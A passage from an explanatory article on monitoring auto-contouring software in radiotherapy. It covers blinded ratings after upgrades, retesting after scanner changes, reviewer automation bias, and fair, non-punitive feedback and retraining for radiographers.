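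Blinded ratings of unedited contours can help show whether reviewers are editing less after an upgrade because the software has improved. At the Beijing hospital studied by Wang and colleagues, two senior oncologists rated unedited contours from the old and new versions on a five-point scale without knowing which was which. The old version averaged 3.26 and the new one 4.02, and 20 of the new version's 21 sets needed minor edits at most, compared with six of the old version's. These ratings are much better evidence that the software improved than the fall in its "failure rate" from 3.3% to 0.6% in the same study. The researchers calculated that rate from the agreement between the software's contours and the final ones, which would also improve if reviewers edited less.

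Scanner changes need a different test because the fixed library consists of scans from the old machine. The software may do as well as before on those scans but badly on the new images. The same applies to an update that changes how the scanner reconstructs its images, and the College says departments might introduce one without considering its effect on auto-contouring. The department therefore needs reference contours for a batch of new scans, ideally including some unusual patients.

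None of this tests the reviewers. Doolan's team points out that repeating the test cases may not detect automation bias or review fatigue, so monitoring has to continue between tests.

### Giving feedback without punishing people

A low edit rate is a reason to look at someone's cases, but it isn't evidence of carelessness. In the cervical cancer study *BAT-RM*, doctors left between 31% and 70% of cases unedited depending on their experience, and the most experienced edited least. Reviewers also see different patients. Brouwer's team in Groningen found that one of three radiographers made a slightly wider range of edits, but drew no firm conclusion because that person might have had different patients.

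Small numbers of contours make individual comparisons even less reliable. Suppose reviewers normally leave 40% of an organ's contours unedited, and one leaves eight of 13 (62%). A typical reviewer would leave at least eight of 13 unedited about 10% of the time. If 40 reviewers all worked in the same way and each reviewed 13 contours, about four would reach that number by chance.

Before speaking to anyone, the physicist in charge of the software should check whether the reviewer's patients, the software version or the contouring instructions have changed. If none of these explains the figures, a colleague can redraw a few of the contours the reviewer left unedited, so that the conversation can be about particular borders. A radiographer can work on "the front wall was 6 mm out in these two patients", but would take "your surface Dice is too high" mainly as an instruction to edit more.

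For the same reason, a department shouldn't set a target for editing. Reviewers could meet it by moving good borders, which would waste time and make some contours worse. League tables would have a similar effect. It is better to show people their own results privately and to discuss anonymised examples with the whole team. Mason's group suggests using cases from the audit in regular training, and the College recommends regular meetings to review discrepancies and a standard way for staff to report them. Staff will report more of their own near misses if managers agree not to use the reports for discipline.

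The response should also fit the cause. A radiographer who can draw the border may just need more time per patient. If she can't draw it, she needs teaching, and a colleague should also check that structure until she passes a new test.

An older project with dosimetrists offers some support for teaching and retesting. *A System for Continual Quality Improvement of Normal Tissue Delineation* describes how a department tested them on individual organs, taught them and tested them again. Average scores improved for 10 of the 11 organs considered for retesting, and the improvement was statistically significant for more than half. If the department picked those organs because their scores were low, some improvement would have occurred by chance. Scores were lowest for small structures such as the lenses, optic nerves and cochlea, so a department with little time for teaching could start with those.
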